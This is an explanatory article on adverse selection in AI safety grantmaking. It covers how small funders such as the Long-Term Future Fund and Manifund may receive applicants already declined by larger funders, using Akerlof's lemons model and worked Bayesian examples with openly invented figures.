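# Adverse selection among applicants to small AI safety funders

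## The funders involved and what adverse selection means

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Philanthropy pays for much of it, and one organisation, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gives far more than any other. Several small funders also make grants, mostly of a few thousand to a few hundred thousand dollars. Some of the people who make these small grants worry about adverse selection, by which they mean that better-informed funders may already have chosen the applicants they want, and those who remain may be weaker or riskier than they look.

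Linch Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, illustrates the worry with a case from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small-grants fund that closed in 2026. Some details are altered for anonymity. An academic asked the fund to pay for a promising-sounding piece of safety research in a field that none of its grantmakers knew, and the application presented the line of research as new. Zhang, then a grantmaker at the fund, asked around until a respected scientist in a neighbouring field explained that people in the subfield pursue this question all the time. The fund rejected the application. If the academic then sent the same document to a private donor, the donor would not learn from it about the enquiries or the refusal. Many of the projects Zhang lists did later get money from other grantmakers or private donors.

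Zhang gives four possible explanations for why a project is still unfunded when a new funder considers it. Other grantmakers may not have looked at it, or one may have rejected it for bad reasons, for reasons that do not matter to the new funder, or for good reasons. Zhang thought that if a project is well known in effective altruism circles (the movement from which much of this money comes) and existing grantmakers have not funded it, there is a "decently high likelihood" that some of them have examined it and decided against it. This is an insider's impression, and Zhang gave no count of how often such projects turn up. Zhang also chose the cases partly because they involved downside risks.

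### Akerlof's used cars

The term "adverse selection" comes from insurance, where the people who most expect to make a claim tend to be the ones who buy a policy. The standard economic model of the problem, from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), is about used cars. An owner who has driven a car for some time knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them.

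Akerlof's worked example shows that adverse selection can stop trade entirely. Quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across the stock of cars. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 3*x*/2 to a potential buyer, so both could gain from a sale. But at a price *p*, owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 3/2 × *p*/2, or 3*p*/4, to a buyer, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, for instance, the cars for sale average 0.5 and a buyer values them at 0.75. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the best quarter of those cars, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. The same shortfall occurs at every price, so no cars are sold.

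The market fails because the owners know more than the buyers and act on it, not just because some cars are bad. If the owners were as ignorant as the buyers, they would offer good and bad cars alike, average quality would stay at 1, and cars would sell at some price between 1 and 1.5.

Grants have no price in this sense, and a strong applicant does not withdraw because a fund is stingy. A closer parallel is a passage on village credit in India later in the same paper. Large city banks lent at prime rates of 6 to 10 per cent, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50. An outsider who borrowed at the banks' rate and lent at something below the moneylenders' would be "apt to attract all the 'lemons'" and make a loss, Akerlof wrote, because the moneylender knew the borrowers personally and the outsider did not. Akerlof (2003), in *Writing "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, reduces the idea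 to a horse trader's question: "if he wants to sell that horse, do I really want to buy it?" A small funder's version would be why nobody else has already paid for the project.

In grantmaking, the better-informed party is usually another funder, though applicants also know which funders have turned them down. Zhang observed that applicants do not always mention these rejections and that other funders often do not think to ask. The applicant pool does not have to unravel as it does in the car market. How much worse it gets depends on how many applicants went to the other funder first and how well that funder tells good projects from bad. If nobody went there first, or if its decisions were no better than chance, the small funder would face no adverse selection.

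A high rejection rate is not evidence of adverse selection, because any open fund gets plenty of weak applications. The LTFF turned down about 84 per cent of applications in 2020, and according to Zhang the usual reason was that the expected results did not justify the cost. A grantmaker can discover that kind of weakness by reading the application, whereas adverse selection concerns what reading will miss. Suppose a small fund receives two proposals that look identical on the page. One has gone only to this fund, while the other was declined by a larger funder that had spoken to the applicant's former colleagues. The second deserves a lower estimate, unless the small fund has some reason to think the larger one was wrong or was looking for something else.

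### The large funder and the small ones

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. Coefficient Giving chose its current name, announced in November 2025, to suit an organisation that advises many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports giving of over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

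Its grants are large. Its biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. In 2025 it publicly listed 226 grants under the two funds most relevant to AI safety. They came to about $400 million, an average of nearly $1.8 million each. The funder has about 70 people working on AI safety.

Coefficient Giving's staff find most grant opportunities through their own research and rarely fund unsolicited proposals, according to its *Apply for Funding* page. Exceptions include standing calls for career-transition funding, for field-building and for founders of new AI safety organisations. A small project without a grant from Coefficient Giving may therefore have applied under one of these calls and been declined, or it may never have come to the funder's attention.

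The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is between Coefficient Giving and the smallest funders in size. Its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations worth $34.33 million, well over the $10–20 million the organisers had expected. They range from about $16,000 to just over $2 million, with a median near $240,000. Twelve evaluators scored the applications, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator. An applicant submits one form and usually needs a small advance, called a Speculation Grant, to be sure of a place in the round. SFF allows six to eight months for a full round and cannot pay individuals unless a charity receives the money for them, so anyone who needs a few months' salary soon has to apply elsewhere.

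On Manifund, a website that Austin Chen founded in 2023, a donor gives budgets to regrantors, who use their own judgement to make grants. The programme began with 14 regrantors and budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that by mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, a mean of about $15,000. Most grants in the 2025 cycle were $10,000 or less, though the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI. Applicants post a public proposal and hope that a regrantor funds it, or a regrantor approaches them, as Nanda did with Forethought.

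Regrantors consider whether other funders have already looked at a project. When Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*, he explained publicly that the existing funding system had missed the project, and so "there's not adverse selection in funding this". He was distinguishing projects that other funders had overlooked from projects they had refused, and the risk of adverse selection comes from the refused ones.

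### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF began in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a group of funds that pool donations from the effective altruism community. Until 2021 it ran three rounds a year, with roughly 50 applications in each. Its new chair then began accepting applications at any time, and their number grew quickly.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
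| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Mean grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

The chair called the fund the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker, and believed this openness brought in good projects that other funders never saw. Staffing did not keep up with applications. The fund managers were part-timers who mostly worked three to ten hours a week for the fund, and by 2023 one manager handled most applications, with a second look from the chair. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founders had been major donors to the same causes, so its collapse sent still more applicants to the fund and made each decision harder. A fund in that position has little time to find out what other funders know about an applicant.

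The LTFF was not wholly separate from Open Philanthropy, the large funder. In the year before *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), Open Philanthropy had provided a substantial share of the LTFF's budget and covered all of EA Funds' operating costs. The LTFF's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy.

Such a fund can become a "funder of last resort" in two ways. Applicants may apply to it only after larger funders have declined, or its managers may decide to fund only projects that nobody else will support. Managers with such a policy know that other funders have declined, and can look for projects that were rejected for reasons unrelated to merit. If applicants simply come to the fund last, its managers may not know about the earlier rejections.

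Neither role was part of the LTFF's formal mandate. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), a public question-and-answer session with its managers, describes the fund's mission as improving humanity's long-term prospects through grants on global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI and pandemics. An older statement of the fund's scope, preserved in Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, gives it a "broad remit" and mentions Open Philanthropy's grantmaking only as a reason a donor might give elsewhere, since Open Philanthropy might well fund many of the same opportunities.

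In practice, people often tried the LTFF first. One of its managers argued in *A qualitative case for LTFF* (2024) that for a significant fraction of technical safety research the fund was the most obvious and "sometimes only place people apply to", because Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to start in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars. The manager still wanted the fund to step in where Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had left an area for reasons other than expected impact. A commenter suggested going further and leaving most early-career grants to Open Philanthropy, so that the LTFF could concentrate on what Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund. That policy would have made the LTFF close to a funder of last resort, but the manager planned to keep making career-transition grants.

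### Closure and successor

EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that it was closing the LTFF and launching a successor, the Transformative AI Fund (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). By then the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh (2026), the fund's departing lead, explained why it was closing. Several funders now run high-volume AI safety programmes, whereas few others made such grants in 2017. He also doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep knowledge they need to spot neglected ideas, and he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Finally, he cited friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. Many of the grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy,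 created legal or reputational risk for the centre, and over time he had begun to limit what he would consider. He did not cite a deteriorating pool of applicants.

About $3.7 million remained. Parikh assigned roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new shared application pool. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to the successor as a seed grant. He retired the LTFF's name because he saw its record as the work of particular people, which a new team had not earned. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on the LTFF since evaluating it in 2023. Its *Effective Altruism Funds* likewise does not extend that evaluation's conclusion to the new fund, which the organisation has not yet evaluated.

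The Long-Term Future Fund no longer accepts applications or donations (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts both. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lowe Lundin (2026) described plans for a full-time team led by him, about $1 million in starting funds, and a first quarterly report before the end of 2026. The new fund focuses on AI and supports work on biological or nuclear risks only where AI is involved. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). Lundin particularly wants to fund promising work that is too small for larger funders to consider. Coefficient Giving may well have neither funded nor rejected the people who apply with such work.

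## How many applicants come after a decline elsewhere

No AI safety funder appears to have published the share of its applicants whom another funder had already declined. The closest figure comes from Asya Bergal, the LTFF chair who also worked at Open Philanthropy. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session run by Linch Zhang, Caleb Parikh and colleagues (2023), an anonymous reader asked what fraction of the best projects the LTFF could not then afford had applied to Open Philanthropy directly. Bergal answered that she had seen "some but not huge amounts of overlap" between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and the applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes, and estimated it at around 10 per cent.

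### What the 10 per cent covers

Bergal's figure counts people who applied to both funders, whatever Open Philanthropy decided and whichever funder they approached first. Only applicants whom Open Philanthropy had already declined could make the LTFF's pool worse than it looked. As a hypothetical example, if Open Philanthropy had declined 60 per cent of the overlapping applicants, and two-thirds of those had applied there first, the share arriving after a decline would be 4 per cent. Any realistic fractions would bring the share below 10 per cent. The LTFF made 263 grants in the year to March 2023. If it had about that many higher-rated applicants, 10 per cent would be 26 applicants and 4 per cent would be 10 or 11.

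Open Philanthropy's staff could look into a project that had never applied, decide against it and never tell the people running it. Bergal's estimate excludes such cases, and nobody has estimated how many there are.

The estimate also leaves out the LTFF's lower-rated applicants, among whom earlier declines may well have been more common. This matters less because the fund was going to reject most of those applications anyway. Bergal and some of her colleagues also sometimes knew what Open Philanthropy thought of an applicant. If they marked an application down for that reason, it dropped out of the higher-rated group, which reduced the overlap within that group.

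Bergal gave no count or method, and she was speaking for herself, not for Open Philanthropy. But few other people had seen both sets of applicants, and no one in the discussion offered a different figure.

### Why the overlap was small in 2023

In September 2023 Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety work, the area where Bergal guessed most of the LTFF's best unfunded opportunities lay. It still funded individuals and research groups that it found by other means, but only one person there worked full-time on technical safety grants. Most of the overlap presumably came through other programmes, such as those of the team that funded community-building. One LTFF manager guessed that this team made 350 to 450 grants a year.

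That manager, Oliver Habryka, also guessed that if most of the LTFF's grantees had applied to Open Philanthropy, they would have either heard nothing for many months or quickly been told that it had no time to evaluate their request and that they should try funders such as the LTFF. He later added that Open Philanthropy might fund a small fraction and reject the rest, though he thought it would rather refer them to other funders. Habryka disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, so he was not neutral, but Bergal agreed that its grantmakers were extremely short of time.

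An applicant sent back this way would have reached the LTFF second, before anyone had judged the project. A survey whose only question was "Did you approach another funder first?" would group that applicant with people Open Philanthropy had investigated and declined.

Many of the LTFF's applicants that summer came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and wanted money to continue research they had started there. People who have just finished a programme have had little time to apply elsewhere and be declined.

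Parikh's breakdown of how applicants heard of the fund is consistent with this. He gave approximate ranges after a brief look at the answers on about the top 200 applications.

| How applicants heard of the LTFF | Share |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism community (forum, local groups, events, personal connections) | 50–60% |
| AI safety and effective altruism programmes, such as MATS | 10–15% |
| Direct outreach by the LTFF | 5–10% |
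| Recommendations from experienced members of the community | 5–10% |
| The LessWrong forum and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours | 5–10% |
| Career advising services | under 5% |
| Previous applicants or grantees | under 5% |
| Online searches | under 5% |

The categories don't include referral by another funder. Such referrals may be counted under "personal connections" or "recommendations", since grantmakers belong to the same community. The answers also concern how people learned about the fund, and someone who read about it on a forum in 2021 could have applied to Open Philanthropy first in 2023. The breakdown makes it unlikely that many strong applicants discovered the LTFF only because a larger funder had sent them there, but it doesn't show how many already knew of the fund and applied to it after a decline elsewhere.

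The LTFF was short of money in the summer of 2023, so it held back applications that would have cleared its earlier funding bar and tried to refer some of them to other grantmakers, according to Linch and colleagues. Zhang also had the impression that Lightspeed Grants, a new funder that year, shared a number of applicants with the LTFF. A small funder that never received anyone from Open Philanthropy could therefore still have received people whom the LTFF had turned down, and Bergal's 10 per cent does not include them.

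### The Future Fund's supply of projects

Zhang thought the Future Fund had been more exposed than the LTFF. The Future Fund was the grantmaking programme of the FTX founders' foundation and operated only in 2022. Zhang thought it was trying to spend a lot of money quickly and that its supply of projects was partly limited to applications that Open Philanthropy had not picked up. Zhang considered this much less of a problem at the LTFF's scale. Zhang made the remark while arguing that the LTFF had achieved more per dollar than the Future Fund. "Not picked up" could also include projects that Open Philanthropy never saw.

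The sizes of the Future Fund's grants make the claim plausible. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in the programme's first months, of which $109 million went to 41 recipients of $500,000 or more. Projects of that size were in Open Philanthropy's usual range, so its staff would have had reason to look at many of them.

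But the Future Fund did not only fund projects that other funders had passed over. Its staff chose 25 of the grants themselves, worth about $73 million, and had expected that the best projects of this kind would largely get funded anyway, so the fund was competing for projects other funders wanted. Its regrantors made another 168 grants, most of which seemed to be opportunities the staff would not otherwise have known about.

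The Future Fund also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants. Its staff had thought they might get much the same applications as other effective altruism funders, such as EA Funds. They rated the result somewhat better than that because they also received some new and ambitious proposals. Afterwards, they considered changing the form to ask for more about applicants' existing funding and pending applications to other funders. Those questions would not have shown which applicants other funders had already declined.

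### The order of funders on Manifund

Manifund's regrantors often fund a project before anyone else does. One of them, Joel Becker, made eight grants in the second half of 2023, totaling about $51,000, and was the first donor to nearly all of the projects. At least three of the recipients had not been looking for money until he suggested it. One was Robert Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, who was unsure whether to ask anyone for support. According to Manifund's 2026 fundraising appeal, Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time, and Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

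Becker said Open Philanthropy had already "sort of" passed on two of the eight projects he funded, though he called the matter complicated. The two were Greg Sadler's organisation GAP, which got $10,000, and Nuño Sempere's project ALERT, which got $8,000. Together they made up a quarter of his grants and about 35 per cent of the money. Eight grants by one person are too few to support a general rate, and "sort of" passing may not amount to a decline. But these cases do show that a project's first funder may not be the first to have considered it.

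The same caution applies to Timaeus, an AI safety research group that Manifund presents as its best early grant. In August 2023 four regrantors gave it about $143,000. Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, said this was the group's first research funding and let them start months earlier than they otherwise would have. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew more about him than a written proposal would have shown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave Timaeus $500,000, and the group eventually merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Neither Hoogland nor Manifund mentions an earlier refusal. Even if another funder had declined the project, its later success would make it a poor example of adverse selection.

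Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund when Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 between August and December 2023. The regrantors were therefore later funders, but the earlier ones had approved Apollo rather than declined it.

Open Philanthropy sometimes funded a project after Manifund's regrantors had. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review for Manifund, Richardson describes how Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Two regrantors quickly gave him $9,000 for the cheaper version. Someone at Open Philanthropy then learned of the project through Manifund's forum post, and the organisation added $5,000 but chose not to fund a glossier report for policymakers. Richardson also describes the case of SaferAI, a French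 organisation that could not take Open Philanthropy's money, according to the regrantor who supported it.

Manifund chose its 2026 examples for a fundraising appeal because they had turned out well, so they overstate how good its grants usually are. They are more useful as evidence of how projects reach it. Of the six successes it lists, it describes only Apollo as coming after larger funders, and none as coming after a refusal. However, applicants and regrantors have little reason to advertise refusals, so their absence from the appeal is weak evidence that there were none.

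### New calls for proposals since 2025

Bergal's estimate depended on conditions that no longer hold. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical AI safety research across 21 areas. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy encouraged them to send one even if they were unsure their project fit. It ran the call partly to find out how much demand for funding there was.

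The call helped raise Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total covered more than 200 grants, not all of which came through the call. The number of applications and the acceptance rate do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot work out how many people the organisation declined.

Many applicants to small AI safety funders had probably been declined elsewhere first. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grantmakers in late 2025 and was having to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. Researchers had shown substantial interest throughout the year, and the team hoped to reopen its call for proposals and perhaps keep it open permanently.

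The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that the first round of its Alignment Project, which funds research in the same field, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101, turning down about 700 at the first stage, and announced 60 grantees. By comparison, the LTFF received 878 applications in its busiest year. If even one in ten of those 700 went on to a small fund, it would receive about 70 more applications, a noticeable increase.

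Small requests now also reach the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) describes how a researcher, Jason Gross, asked Jake Mendel, a grantmaker there, for $10,000 to pay for computing. A request of that size would have been typical for the LTFF in 2023. Mendel encouraged Gross to think bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and a colleague, who founded a company. Mendel spends most of his time drawing out better proposals like this rather than sorting through applications. When a large funder finds strong applicants early and expands their plans, small funders lose some of their best applicants, in addition to gaining some that the large funder rejected.

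AI governance has worked differently. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for that field, which closed in January 2026, usually offered new grantees between $200,000 and $2 million a year. Coefficient Giving preferred that smaller projects go to other funders, but they could still apply if those funders had rejected them. It was therefore offering to be the funder of last resort for small governance projects, and any adverse selection would have affected it. Typical grants from the Transformative AI Fund are below $200,000, so its governance applicants had reason to try a fund of that kind before Coefficient Giving.

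Applicants may not have followed that order. Coefficient Giving meant its expression of interest to take no more than an hour, and aimed to answer most people within a week and everyone within three weeks. The LTFF's median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days. An applicant could therefore try the large funder and have an answer before a small fund replied.

Other applicants were declined for reasons that had little to do with them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed on 7 February 2026, and less than three weeks later the organisation announced that it was winding down the fund behind the request. It kept evaluating the proposals but expected to support fewer than it had planned. Some of the applicants it then declined would have been funded if the fund had continued. A small funder could receive applications from them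 later that year and find nothing in their proposals to explain the refusal.

Small funders will probably keep receiving applicants who were declined elsewhere. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it expected to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", and that staff time remained the main limit on its work. That month it also launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, which gives people with such plans a reason to apply there first.

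All this suggests that the share of small-fund applicants who have already applied to Coefficient Giving is higher than in 2023, at least in technical safety. The size of the increase is unknown, and 10 per cent is no longer a safe upper limit for that share.

### Who could measure the share

Coefficient Giving and EA Funds could mostly answer this question for the LTFF by matching their application records. Coefficient Giving has records of who applied to it, when, and what it decided. EA Funds handled the LTFF's applications, more than 1,000 of which the fund evaluated between January 2022 and April 2023 alone. Matching the records by name and project would show what share of applicants had applied to both, in what order, and with what outcome. A random sample would be enough. If 10 per cent of 200 sampled LTFF applications had come after a decline, the true share would probably be within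 about four percentage points of that. With a larger sample, they could also compare the applications that the LTFF funded with those it rejected, and the years before the 2025 call with those after it.

Coefficient Giving could do much of the work on Manifund's applicants by itself, because most Manifund proposals are public. The Transformative AI Fund could ask every new applicant which funders had declined the project and when. Applicants might omit some declines, and they could not report decisions they were never told about. If Open Philanthropy's staff considered a project without an application and did not pursue it, the only evidence is in their notes and memories.

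## What an earlier decline says about a project

A project that one funder has declined is less likely to be good than one that nobody has assessed, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Suppose a funder receives 100 applications. Twenty are good, meaning the funder would want to pay for them if it knew everything about them, and 80 are weak. The funder approves 70 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the weak ones. These figures are invented because no AI safety funder appears to have published real ones.

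The funder makes 22 grants, 14 of them to good projects. It declines the other 78 applications, of which 6 are good and 72 are weak. A declined project picked at random therefore has a 7.7 per cent chance of being good, compared with 20 per cent before the decision.

The calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a decline = odds before × (share of good projects declined ÷ share of weak projects declined)

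The odds that a project is good start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The funder declines 30 per cent of good projects and 90 per cent of weak ones, so the likelihood ratio for a decline is 30/90, or one third. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 1 to 12, so a declined project has a 1 in 13 chance of being good.

A decline from a very selective funder is weaker evidence against a project than one from a generous funder. Suppose a funder has so little money or staff time that it approves only 30 per cent of good projects and 2 per cent of weak ones. A grant from it is a strong recommendation, since 79 per cent of its grants go to good projects. But 15 per cent of the applications it declines are also good, because it turns down most good projects. If it instead approved 90 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of weak ones, only about 3 per cent of declined applications would be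 good. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many good proposals, which puts it closer to the selective funder.

The LTFF accepted a larger share of applications than any of these invented funders except the last. According to a payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, it accepted 37.4 per cent of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or 50.0 per cent excluding desk rejections (quick refusals without a full evaluation). The two rates imply that desk rejections made up about 40 per cent of all rejections, so someone who knew only that the LTFF had declined a project could not tell whether the fund had fully evaluated it.

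### Unread applications and excluded categories

Now suppose the first funder sends back half of its 100 applications unread, choosing them without regard to quality. Those 50 include 10 good projects. The funder reads the other 50 and approves 7 good projects and 4 weak ones, which leaves 3 good and 36 weak. Of the 89 unfunded projects, 13 are good, or 14.6 per cent. A second funder that knows only that a project is unfunded should put the chance that it is good at 14.6 per cent. That estimate should go back up to 20 per cent if the second funder learns that the project was sent back unread, and down to 7.7 per cent if it learns that the first funder read and declined it.

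A funder may also refuse a whole category of work on principle. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker reported in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Such a rule excludes good and weak projects alike, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a decline is not evidence about quality. The edges of a category are often vague, and the grantmaker described these ones as fuzzy, so an applicant near the edge may not know whether the project was declined under the rule or on the merits.

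Linch Zhang's four possible explanations for an unfunded project fit into this calculation. If nobody looked at the project, or if a funder rejected it for reasons that do not matter to the new funder, its chance of being good stays at 20 per cent. Rejection for bad reasons corresponds roughly to the 6 good projects that the first funder read and declined, and rejection for good reasons to the 72 weak ones. Zhang observed that new grantmakers can rarely tell which explanation applies. They have to average the project's chance of being good across all four, weighted by how common each one is.

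Niki Kotsenko, commenting on Zhang's post, proposed a similar list of reasons for a rejection. The proposer may be bad, in which case everyone should decline. The proposal may have been bad, but the applicant has probably improved it since. The project may not have suited that grantmaker. Finally, the application may have been fine, but the grantmaker ran out of money. Kotsenko noted that a rejection would be a very strong negative signal if all rejections happened for the first reason and no negative signal if they all happened for the last. Kotsenko asked whether anyone knew the proportions, but nobody in the discussion supplied them.

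If applicants revised their projects before reapplying and turned 9 of the 72 weak ones into good ones, the number of good projects among the 78 declined would rise from 6 to 15. That is 19 per cent, almost the same share as in a fresh pool. But applicants seldom get the help they would need to improve their projects. Zhang said that in most cases like those in the post, the LTFF did not give applicants detailed reasons for declining them.

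A decline because the funder ran out of money can be a good sign about a project. If the first funder had decided to approve an application and then found its budget empty, the project would belong with the 22 that passed the test, 64 per cent of which are good. Kotsenko wondered whether a poor fit with the first funder might also be a positive signal. Such a project would be more likely to be good than the average unfunded one, because nobody has yet picked out the good projects in an excluded category, but its chance of being good would be no higher than the 20 per cent of a fresh pool.

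### The second funder's grants

Suppose a second funder is as good at judging applications as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first funder's. If it drew on a fresh pool, 64 per cent of its grants would go to good projects. If it received the 78 declined applications instead, it would approve about 4 of the 6 good projects and 7 of the 72 weak ones, so the share would be only 37 per cent. To get back to 64 per cent while still approving 70 per cent of the good projects, it would have to approve only one weak project in 30, where the first funder approved one in 10.

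In these invented figures, a grant from the declined pool is about 1.7 times as likely to go to a weak project as a grant from a fresh pool. Lending data give a similar ratio. Carmichael (2017), in *The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market*, found 192 borrowers whom the American lender Lending Club had apparently rejected and its rival Prosper had accepted on the same day. These borrowers were twice as likely to default as other Prosper borrowers with the same interest rate, loan term and loan amount. Prosper had treated the two groups alike, so Lending Club's rejection contained information that Prosper lacked.

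This problem can arise even when applicants go to the small funder first. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay of advice to a new grantmaker, explains that a grant decides whether a project gets money only when nobody else would have funded it. Suppose all 100 applicants go to the small funder first and would have gone to the large one if declined. The small funder makes 22 grants, 14 of them to good projects. The large funder would have approved about 10 of those 14 good projects and perhaps one of the 8 weak ones. That leaves 11 or so projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded, of which 37 per cent are good, the same share as in grants from the declined pool. The small funder's other grants still have some value, because they leave the large funder with more to spend elsewhere.

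### Independent and shared errors

If the second funder made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would decline all 78 applications again, and the 6 good projects would stay unfunded however many such funders they tried. Suppose instead that the second funder repeats the first one's verdict in half of all cases and judges the rest independently. It then makes about 6 grants from the declined pool, compared with 11 if it judged every application independently, and 37 per cent of them still go to good projects. On these assumptions, shared errors reduce the number of grants to previously declined projects without changing the quality of those grants.

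Real funders are somewhere in between. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which concerns hiring, argues that fully independent errors are implausible because human judges share a culture, biases and some of their information. AI safety grantmakers also have a lot in common, and the LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy as well. But the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who wrote about Good Ventures reported plenty of disagreement among colleagues, even within the AI staff, about which grants were good enough to recommend. Some declined applications would have been funded if a different grantmaker had evaluated them.

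Data on how often two AI safety funders agree are not public, but hiring offers a comparison. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) followed the same job applicants across several employers that used screening models from the company pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were unsuccessful in all ten, and the overall pattern of rejections differed systematically from what independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, however, every applicant would have been recommended by at least one pymetrics model.

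Whether shared errors are good depends on whether one cares more about the share of grants that go to good projects or the number of good projects missed. Two funders with identical errors make 22 grants between them, 64 per cent to good projects, and miss 6 good projects. With independent errors they make about 33 grants, only 54 per cent to good projects, but miss fewer than 2. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Zhang had a similar worry about grantmakers who coordinate closely, and thought a network of independent funders would be less likely to overlook unusual but excellent projects.

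Several declines also count for more when they are independent. After two independent declines, the odds that a project is good are 1 to 36, or a 2.7 per cent chance. If the second funder declined only because the first had, as in an information cascade, the two declines count as one and the chance is still 7.7 per cent. The commenter Michael Dickens concluded from this that one should defer more to other evaluators in fields where most of them do their own investigating.

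### One project and the whole pool

An earlier decline can greatly change the estimate for one project but have little effect on a funder's whole pool. If 10 per cent of applicants were declined elsewhere, the share of good projects in the pool falls only from 20 to 18.8 per cent. Bergal's estimate implies that fewer than 10 per cent of the LTFF's stronger applicants in 2023 had been declined elsewhere. The table applies the same invented test to pools with different shares of declined applicants.

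| Applicants declined elsewhere | Good projects in the pool | Grants that go to good projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 64% |
| 4% | 19.5% | 63% |
| 10% | 18.8% | 62% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 58% |
| 50% | 13.8% | 53% |
| All | 7.7% | 37% |

When 10 per cent of applications are for projects that another funder has declined, a funder that never asks about earlier declines does almost as well as one that receives no such applications. It makes about 21 grants per 100 applications, and only one or two go to declined projects. When the share is 50 per cent, almost half of its grants go to weak projects.

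In the comments on *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025), a post about an AI tool for evaluating grants, Austin Chen of Manifund shared his intuition that the losses from adverse selection were "pretty negligible" compared with the potential gains from growing the field, though he was not very confident. Trevor Levin agreed that other problems were bigger in general, but said he would worry more when the sum was large, the organisation had existed for some time or the project was risky. He noted that small grants were more likely to have escaped the big funders' notice altogether. Their views may differ because Chen was considering total losses while Levin was picking out individual cases. Levin's first two conditions make it more likely that a better-informed funder has already looked and declined, so an old organisation that needs a large grant could be close to the 7.7 per cent figure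 even if most of the pool is close to 20.

### Borrowers who try several banks

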